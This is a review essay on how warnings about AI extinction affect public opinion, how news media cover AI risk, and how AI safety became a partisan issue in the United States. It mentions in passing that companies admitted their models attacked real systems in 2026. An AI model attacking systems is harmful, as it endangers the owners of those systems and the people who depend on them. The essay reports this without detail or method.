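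*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the institutional version of the distraction argument into three questions about each effect that critics attribute to talk of extinction: whether it occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it then distracts anyone from present harms. A simpler explanation for the rush of investment is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development gave people more reason to worry. According to the paper, executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but fear of extinction is unlikely to have made them prominent.

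The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes in 2025 also only partly fits the distraction argument. The British institute lost its remit on bias, which looks like crowding out, but the American announcement left out loss of control too, so national security seems to have displaced both concerns. A test would need to follow grants, committee hearings and news coverage over several years, and to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT.

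### How far a single warning moves people

In an American experiment from May 2024, bad news about AI changed opinions more than good news did. About 3,000 people read either a short definition of AI or a mock news article of roughly 400 words. The positive article described better health care, safer streets and personal tutoring. The negative one covered the same subjects but described errors, surveillance and pupils who might never learn to write. On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67, while the positive one raised it by 0.24.

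The gloomy article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 and weakened people's belief that science solves more problems than it creates. The cheerful article changed neither. Good news may still matter on narrower questions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that praise of AI's environmental benefits reduced support for regulation. But the gloomy article combined several ordinary harms, so it cannot show which of them caused these effects, or what effect a warning of extinction would have had.

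Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, although they were testing whether it matters when writers describe AI as if it were a person. Some participants read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Among 718 participants, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

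To check that reading could change anyone's views in one sitting, Hou and colleagues gave another 100 people, of whom 97 passed the reading test, a "Doomsday" packet of unedited extracts from three articles, one of which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change, were about 147,000 for societal impact and 37 for safety testing, both very strong evidence of a change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed views about humans losing control of AI, the central concern in the extinction argument.

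The loss of confidence in testing would be awkward for campaigners who want governments to require tests, but it is the less reliable of the two results. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, whereas they asked the same question about society both times. They also measured the packet's effect by the change among its readers, without comparing it with the change in the other groups.

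### The Harvard audience

At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, MIRI president Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common objections before the audience asked questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards.

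In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people to choose one of seven ranges, so the median moved from the middle of one range (40% to 60%) to the middle of the next. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The table groups the audience by how much they already knew about the subject and omits one person who had heard nothing about it.

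| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' answers shifted most, and those of self-described experts shifted slightly the other way, although only two experts changed their answers. This is consistent with Field's experiment, in which AI experts barely reacted to a short passage. The results cover the 89 of about 180 attendees who answered both surveys. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and their initial median estimate was ten times that of AI researchers. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The study had no comparison group, and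 one of its two authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured.

People with less interest in the subject are harder to persuade. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* showed members of the American public one of eleven arguments and asked them for the probability of doom before and after. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. One of the eleven was a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and people found it among the most compelling.

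In AI Impacts' first round, where counterarguments appeared below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. The Harvard audience also heard objections but still moved upwards, perhaps because Soares was there to answer each one. AI Impacts describes its poll as small and scrappy, and the noisy answers suggest that many people have no settled probability in mind.

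### Which warnings campaigners should prefer

Some organisations that want stronger regulation have concluded that they should talk about extinction less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

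Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and care more about dangers they can relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test did not examine them or measure whether anyone changed their mind. A message that ranks last against others can still persuade people, as the extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did. Focus groups also suggested that people who worry about losing their jobs often see retraining as their own responsibility, so the winning theme may not lead to political action.

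The wording of an extinction warning may also matter. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that some people who consider AI a large danger may still reject the 22-word statement of May 2023 because they do not think AI is comparable to pandemics or nuclear war.

Parties run tests of this kind too. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises a survey by Blue Rose Research that linked AI to the cost of living. ITIF points out that, according to the final slide, the purpose was to find the wording that most "increases support for Democrats". That does not make the answers false, but a message that wins votes for a party may not inform people about AI.

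### Does the speaker matter?

A warning is hard to separate from the person who gives it. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters quotations from five public figures without naming the speakers. Both researchers work for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal preemption of state AI laws.

| Hidden speaker | What the quotation said | Voters who agreed |
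| --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

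Because the names were hidden, the results cannot show whether a pope is a better messenger than a senator. They are also only a rough measure of how popular the ideas are, because Leo asks engineers to be moral, which few people would oppose, while Andreessen makes a huge claim about the history of civilisation. None of the five quotations is a warning of extinction.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that did vary party. Each respondent considered the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district, paired with one position on AI, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Support for preemption hurt Republicans badly in the states Trump had won most easily, but not elsewhere. Toscano and Stone conclude that no pro-AI position wins votes, although they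 report that Republicans in Democratic states favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption. They admit that people are poor judges of what would change their votes. The experiment also did not measure how candidates affect opinions on AI.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how statements by a fictitious politician of no stated party affected opinion. In autumn 2024 they gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs, or no statement. Among people given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement made people no more willing to sign a petition,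 and the other two made them about three percentage points less willing. Of the whole sample, 43% said they would sign a petition and about 3% did, which is a good reason to be cautious about any study that measures only intentions.

Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements mostly weakened people's existing views. The pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mainly among people who were already optimistic. They inferred that politicians had little to gain from fighting over AI, but the 2026 campaign has made that conclusion outdated. The study also gave its politician no party, and a statement from a real Republican or Democrat might have strengthened people's existing views instead.

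DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and told some of them beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party. This short message made the chatbot 28% less persuasive, and people argued back more. A scientist's warning could probably lose persuasive power in the same way if voters associate the scientist with the other side.

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would give people the same warning of extinction attributed to Trump, Bernie Sanders, an AI researcher or no one. The studies above each cover part of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment that ran from August to November 2026, asked participants to think about their economic identity or another identity before dividing $100 among four organisations. It varied how people thought of themselves, which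 is related to party loyalty, but not who was speaking.

### How long the effect lasts

Most of these studies measured opinions within minutes, but Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. By then, a single statement about AI and jobs no longer had a detectable effect on whether participants wanted politicians to intervene or which policies they preferred, although an American election and the fall of the German government had come in between.

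Repetition might have a more lasting effect. Hou and colleagues suggest that wording effects too small to matter in one sitting could add up over years of exposure, and the same may be true of warnings. But three years of prominent warnings did not start a mass movement, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

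The Existential Risk Observatory has a better way to track the slow effects of warnings. Since December 2022 it has asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counted how many mention AI. Unlike nearly every other survey question on the subject, this one does not prompt people to think of AI. But it cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of everything else people have seen of AI since 2022, including the chatbots on their phones.

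## How do the news media present AI risk?

Researchers use content analysis to measure how many warnings about AI the press prints. They collect a large set of articles and sort them by fixed rules. In most recent studies, a language model sorts the articles and people check a sample. Experiments on readers can show how a warning affects them, but not how common such warnings are.

Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that about 10% of stories mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. These figures include passing mentions, so they don't measure how often journalists discuss AI's dangers.

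### How often extinction comes up

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, analysed American coverage of AI and the cues that prominent people give the public. For an experiment, they picked three themes that had been prominent in the press over the previous year: racial bias in decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of language models. Extinction was not among them. This selection does not measure how much coverage each theme received, but counts of coverage also suggest that extinction was not a leading theme.

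*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to identify 16,312 that reported some harm from AI. Existential risk, which included loss of control, came up in 7.24% of those, or about 1,180 articles. That is less than 3% of the full collection. Half of the 16,312 covered social harms such as job losses and election manipulation, and a third covered legal harms such as privacy violations and discrimination.

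The count is rough. GPT-4o matched the human coders only moderately across the full list of harms, so Allaham and colleagues kept the six categories in which it caught at least 70% of the cases the coders had marked. They also could not read paywalled articles, which probably leaves out some of the newspapers that policymakers read most. Even a large error would leave extinction a minority subject. Nicholas Diakopoulos, one of the three researchers, complains in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI", but by his team's count roughly 13 in 14 articles about AI's harms did not mention extinction or loss of control.

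General warnings became much more common in news coverage of AI after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles published in the six months before and after the launch by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. A program labelled each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as someone giving a warning. The share of warning labels tripled after the launch, and the share of articles with any danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then read 400 of the sentences labelled as describing danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it.

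Much of that growth came from fraud and abuse, and much of the rest came from unspecified threats, which roughly doubled. The pause letter of March 2023 also came out in the later months, so ChatGPT is not the only possible cause. *The AI stories we tell* (2026) reports a complaint about similar vagueness from Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, who said that journalists use "AI" as a catch-all without making clear which technology they mean.

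The newest figures come from *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), published by CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients. It covers 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026, and tracks 16 storylines. The four most common presented AI as a productivity miracle, as something that needs guardrails, as a trusted partner and as an arms race. "AI as an existential threat" was not among them. Loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025 but fell behind cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2026. The data end before the companies disclosed their security-test incidents and before the insiders' warnings of September, so extinction and loss of control have probably become more prominent since.

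### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Political differences appeared early in coverage of facial recognition. Shaikh and Moran's *Recognize the bias?* (2024) examined 451 articles on the technology from 23 American outlets. Left-leaning outlets focused more on ethical problems, while right-leaning ones wrote more about abuses by foreign governments and about benefits such as help for the police.

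In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) extended the comparison to AI's harms in general. They sorted 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, using political ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. An article could report several harms.

| Harm reported | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse by people with bad intentions | 36.2% | 43.1% |
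| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental damage | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets reported AI discrimination more often than left-leaning ones, partly because they focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial-recognition match. Some right-leaning articles described misuse as a government plot to "make AI woke", while some left-leaning ones described it as a way to "push far-right agenda on social media".

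Allaham and colleagues, however, found no politicised language in coverage of safety failures. Left-leaning outlets described unreliable products with guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets described systems capable of mass harm or extinction. In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets also mentioned existential risk somewhat more often (9.1% of articles on harms, against 6.8%). This fits the populist right's later interest in the subject better than it fits Trump's "AI Hoax".

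The right-leaning group made up only 5.8% of the American sample, or about 460 articles, and the data end in October 2024. Up to then, the partisan argument in the press was mostly about bias and censorship. British research is also mixed. According to Allaham and colleagues, a 2018 study found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, but a later study of headlines found no strong polarisation.

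### Who gets quoted

Journalists have relied heavily on companies for as long as researchers have measured AI coverage. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* examines eight months of reporting in six British outlets, where nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. Shaikh and Moran likewise found that AI companies supplied more of the information about facial recognition than anyone else.

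*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined who appeared in only one newspaper, The New York Times, from January to March 2024. Most of the people quoted worked for technology companies. The newspaper tended to call them "experts" when it discussed what a technology could do, whereas it described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert" and usually cast academics and campaigners as sceptics. Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology in the public interest.

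| Study | Coverage | Who spoke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters Institute | Six British outlets, 2018 | Industry: 33% of sources |
| Barakat | The New York Times, early 2024 | Technology industry: 67% of people quoted |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets in 45 markets, early 2026 | Chief executives 30%, other executives 25%, regulators 22%, academics 14%, NGOs and think tanks 3% |

These shares do not form a trend, because each study counted differently and Sanchis's executives include people from companies that only use AI. Her summary also says chief executives make up "almost half" of all voices, which her chart contradicts. "Almost half" is closer to the 43% that CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives for 2025.

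Some executives warn about AI, so coverage that relies on them is not always positive. Dario Amodei's share of the coverage of AI leaders rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, after Anthropic clashed with the US government over military uses of AI and export controls. Readers may therefore hear about catastrophic risk mainly from an executive who sells AI, which makes it easy to suspect regulatory capture. In Sanchis's survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, academics were the most trusted voices on AI and chief executives were among the least trusted.

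### Doomers against accelerationists

Reporters often present AI risk as a contest between "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that opinions are more varied, and cites pieces with headlines such as "Two warring visions of AI". Researchers who map the debate usually find more than two positions. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) adds critical scholars who care most about surveillance, exploitation and racial bias, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions a study that identified four narratives in AI news: existential risk, accelerationism, immediate harms and a balance of risks.

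When the news media present AI risk as a two-sided contest, ethics advocates such as Timnit Gebru and moderate sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor fit neither side. This framing also makes it easy to match each side to a party, even though Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders would be on the same side.

Covering AI risk as a contest also encourages reporters to give both sides equal time whatever their evidence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies what she calls the AI panic, accuses a documentary of this in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026). She objects that the film puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she calls "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Equal time can mislead, but her example compares the two people's reputations rather than their evidence, and it would fail if Li were paired with Geoffrey Hinton,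 an eminent computer scientist who also warns of extinction. How much time each side deserves also depends on the claim. The companies themselves admit that their models attacked real systems in 2026, so a debate over whether it happened would be false balance. But AI researchers are divided on the chance of extinction, so a reporter has no settled answer to defer to.

Personal probability estimates make convenient headlines because a figure such as 10% or 99% looks like a measurement and can be attributed to a named person. Researchers do not seem to have counted how many headlines use them. Estimates change with the wording of the question, as they did in Katja Grace's surveys, so readers learn very little from a number reported without its question. A bare number also leads readers to place the speaker on a side before hearing any reasons.

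### The complaint about panic and funded advocates

Weiss-Blatt (2023) wrote that the mass media "plays a key role in promoting AI Doomers", and her list of doomers included Sam Altman. Others add that advocates pay for the coverage. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career reporters in newsrooms, paid the salary of the journalist who wrote the story. One of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, was one of the nonprofits in the story.

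Three publications then described the fellowship, and their reports agree on most of the facts:

- Semafor began with OpenAI's private complaint to NBC. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, presented the affair as a battle between accelerationists and sceptics, and reported that NBC had "quietly" added a disclosure. He quoted Tarbell, its largest funder and a media executive who thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy". He kept his own advice, that editors should think twice about such reporters, for a section marked as opinion, and he disclosed that Semafor had briefly had a Tarbell fellow itself.
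- The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* began with donors "paying to insert reporters" into newsrooms. It mentioned NBC's disclosure but not OpenAI's complaint. It also quoted Tarbell's director on editorial independence, well below the accusation.
- Talking Biz News, a trade site, summarised Semafor's story. Roush (2025), in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, wrote that critics had funded "a lot of" AI coverage.

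Roush's phrase goes well beyond the evidence, since the programme had 16 fellows in 2025 and AI appears in about a tenth of all English-language stories. The Examiner's review also does not match its headline well. Its reporters found that safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent subjects but gave no counts, and their examples included eating disorders, deepfakes, bigoted chatbots and energy use. Ethics advocates have raised most of these issues for years. The conflict of interest in the NBC story was real, and readers deserved the disclosure from the start. It is a reason to change how newsrooms handle paid fellows, but it is not evidence that the fellowship shaped coverage as a whole.

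Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared news coverage of AI in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used GPT-4o and Gemini to extract the lesson of each story in 8,924 articles about AI from 12 outlets, published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson. About a third of them were negative in tone, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But 40.8% of North American articles on other subjects were negative, and the gap in cautionary lessons shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for tone. The articles on other subjects came from the same searches for "AI", so they are not a perfect sample of ordinary news. The two models also often disagreed about the exact lesson.

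Most of the negativity that critics notice is therefore typical of American news. Coverage became more alarmed in 2023, but academics usually define a moral panic as a period of intense and mostly negative discussion, and 47% of the articles in Sanchis's sample for early 2026 were positive. In *The next media fueled moral technology panic*, Dubèl, Wolfers and Jonkman also note that there is limited evidence for the common belief that news media create such panics.

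### The complaint about industry promotion

Critics on the other side say that journalists repeat companies' claims without checking them. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, draws on published research to make this case in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", and Canadian researchers who found "very few critical voices" in established media. Most of that work predates the boom in generative AI, and Nielsen acknowledges that early British headlines about ChatGPT swung between promise and danger.

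The evidence on sources strongly supports this complaint, but the evidence that coverage neglects risk is weaker and getting weaker. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, the positive share of coverage in CARMA's samples fell from 57% to 47%, and mentions of risk rose from 28% to 33% of all mentions of risks and opportunities. CARMA sells advice to companies that want better coverage, so it has little reason to exaggerate how friendly the press already is. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal wrote most about the technology's effects on society and the economy. A newspaper can often quote executives and still report job losses, although it may leave the executives to explain them.

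AI companies also fund journalism, which neither Semafor nor the Examiner mentioned. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports on OpenAI's support for the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms. In 2024 OpenAI also set up a fellowship programme with the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Rolls out AI Academy for News Organizations* lists the publishers that OpenAI names as partners, including News Corp, the Financial Times, Condé Nast and Axios itself. If Tarbell's funding is a reason to doubt the journalism it supports, the same is true of OpenAI's, and more publishers depend on OpenAI's money.

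Publishers also have reasons to be hostile. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, told an industry conference in June 2026 that AI companies were using newspapers' work "to build replacement products". Sulzberger denies being against AI in *why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*. The Nation (2026) points out that the news executives in his audience had a commercial interest in the campaign he proposed.

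When an AI executive such as Altman warns of extinction, Weiss-Blatt would count a front-page story about it as panic, while AlgorithmWatch would count it as promotion. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that the heads of AI companies gained from such warnings, which politicians and journalists probably found easier to relate to than statistical bias.

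## How did AI safety become a party issue in the United States?

American politicians at first treated AI as a shared problem. House members founded an AI caucus in 2017, and senators followed in 2019. State legislators introduced nearly 150 bills on AI between 2019 and 2022, and some passed with strong support from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how such laws passed and why agreement became rarer after 2022. They think the early agreement had little to do with the technology itself and was possible because AI was so new that neither party had a fixed position, so a bill's sponsors could still choose how to present it.

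### What lawmakers thought before and after ChatGPT

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. About 2% replied, a total of 129 offices in 44 states. Of these respondents, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, and the parties did not differ significantly.

| Legislators who said that... | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
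| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| They would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| The risks of personalised recommendations outweigh the benefits | 53% | 48% |
| They prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| The risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| The risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

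Democrats and Republicans in the sample agreed that AI was risky but not on how far government should go. They differed most on policing and weapons, which the parties already argued about. Republicans were also about 31 points less willing to build up the government's own expertise in AI. The agreement on risk may be weaker than it looks, because the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a real gap of 15 points could easily be mistaken for chance.

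A larger survey suggests that the parties moved closer together in the months after ChatGPT came out. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Republican support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68%, and Democratic support from 75% to 84%, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials of both parties expected much the same harms and differed mainly over particular policies. The findings may not extend to members of Congress, but they are good evidence that AI regulation was not bound to divide the parties.

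### Four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues describe four things that can turn an unfamiliar subject into a party fight:

- **Problem definitions.** Lawmakers of both parties may worry that nobody can see how a program reaches its decisions. If a sponsor describes the same program as racially biased, they tend to fall back on their parties' existing positions on race.
- **Policy tools.** Republicans will often accept a duty to notify people, but resist rules that enlarge government or burden business.
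- **Stakeholders.** Academics can reassure both sides, whereas a contest between industry and civil rights groups tells each party which side it is on.
- **The policy field.** Specialists call an established field such as insurance or criminal justice a policy subsystem. It has its own experts, lobbies and old quarrels, and an AI bill that enters the field inherits them.

AI touches many fields, so sponsors can look for one where their bill will meet the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". They tested the idea on four cases in which states passed laws regulating AI.

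| Law | What it did | How the parties voted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened up the workings of software that judges use to decide whom to release before trial | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019, amended 2021 | Made employers tell applicants when AI reviews their interview videos. The amendment made some report applicants' race | Both in favour in 2019, but a small group of Republicans opposed the amendment |
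| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination | On party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

The Idaho bill began as a measure against racial bias, and its first version required proof that the software was free of it. When opponents denied that there was any bias, its Republican sponsor said that at a minimum the public should be able to see "inside the black box". Lawmakers dropped the bias requirement and kept the transparency requirement. A civil liberties witness reminded them of a lawsuit over Idaho's use of software in its health programme for the poor. This made the bill look like a check on government rather than a reform of criminal justice. One of its strongest supporters was the head of a trade group for bail insurers, who would lose business if software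 helped judges release more people without bail.

The two Colorado laws make the best comparison because the same state passed them a year apart. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against the insurance bill or asked for large changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. The 2022 bill was tougher but won more Republican votes.

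These are only four episodes, all of which ended in a law, and the triggers are broad enough that almost any party fight would fit at least one. Agreement on mild measures may also conceal disagreement, as Jacobson and colleagues admit. For example, a Democrat may vote for a notification rule as a step towards stronger rules, and a Republican may vote for it to prevent them. The laws concerned discrimination and privacy, which belong more to AI ethics than to AI safety. Even so, the triggers describe what happened to AI safety surprisingly well.

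### From Biden's order to Vance in Paris

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. He used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The order also covered discrimination, workers and privacy, which many Democrats saw as part of the same problem as safety. But the parties had long disagreed on those subjects, so a Republican could object to how the order defined the problem, to its use of federal power and to Biden himself.

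The Republican platform of July 2024 made AI safety a party issue in two sentences. It promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, the party supported AI development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing". The platform did not mention loss of control or biological weapons. Elon Musk had already encouraged this focus on speech. Axios reported in June 2024 that he was leading an effort to redefine AI safety as removing companies' guardrails against offensive speech.

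That summer California's Democrats fought over AI safety in its narrower sense. Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and let the state sue them if a model caused a catastrophe. Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Musk, who had spent months attacking "woke" guardrails, supported it. Democratic majorities passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

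The triggers only partly explain this episode. The bill used a strong policy tool and threatened an industry that matters a great deal to California, so the politicians closest to that industry resisted. But the split was within one party, and Jacobson and colleagues' framework is mainly about conflict between Democrats and Republicans. It explains less when a party's own donors, employers and activists want different things.

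Trump kept the platform's promise by revoking Biden's order within a week of returning to office (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). On 23 January 2025 he signed a replacement titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). In it he called for AI systems free from "ideological bias", again treating the problem as one of censorship.

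At an international summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that he had not come to talk about AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity". Jacobson and colleagues cite this passage as a sign of the change. Vance also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller rivals. His speech was a much clearer signal from a party leader than the Republican platform, because he set aside the subject of AI safety itself, whereas the platform had objected to a Democratic president's order. Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" then put the complaint about bias into federal purchasing rules, though it left research on controlling AI alone.

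### The 99 to 1 vote

Republican leaders and the White House also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, as did Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn first negotiated a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

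The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates the opposition to it. Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed, because defending the provision would have gained him nothing. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes Congress as "essentially unanimous" in defeating the moratorium, but this is true only of the Senate, since the House had already passed it. The vote does show that many Republicans would not override their own states for the sake of AI companies, though it has little to do with loss of control.

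In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws. Newsom had just signed Senate Bill 53, a milder successor to the California bill he had vetoed, and Anthropic had supported it. The company had also hired former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute. Sacks's accusation worked through the stakeholder trigger, because Republicans who associate safety rules with a company that employs former Biden officials care less about what the rules contain. The accusation may still be partly right, but neither Anthropic's hiring nor its support for a law can prove it.

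That December, Trump signed an order that did part of what Congress had refused to do, directing his administration to sue states over AI laws and withhold some federal money from them. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the order depended on winning in court or scaring states into dropping their laws. Sanders and Schneier think it broke the Republicans' claim to be the populist party, because it served business leaders against voters in both Republican and Democratic states. They are critics of the industry who wrote their article to urge candidates to campaign on AI, but conservative populists made much the same complaint.

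### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the June order

In early 2026 the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic moved to military uses of AI. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. This was odd for a government that disliked AI regulation, since it was now punishing a private company for the terms on which it sold its software.

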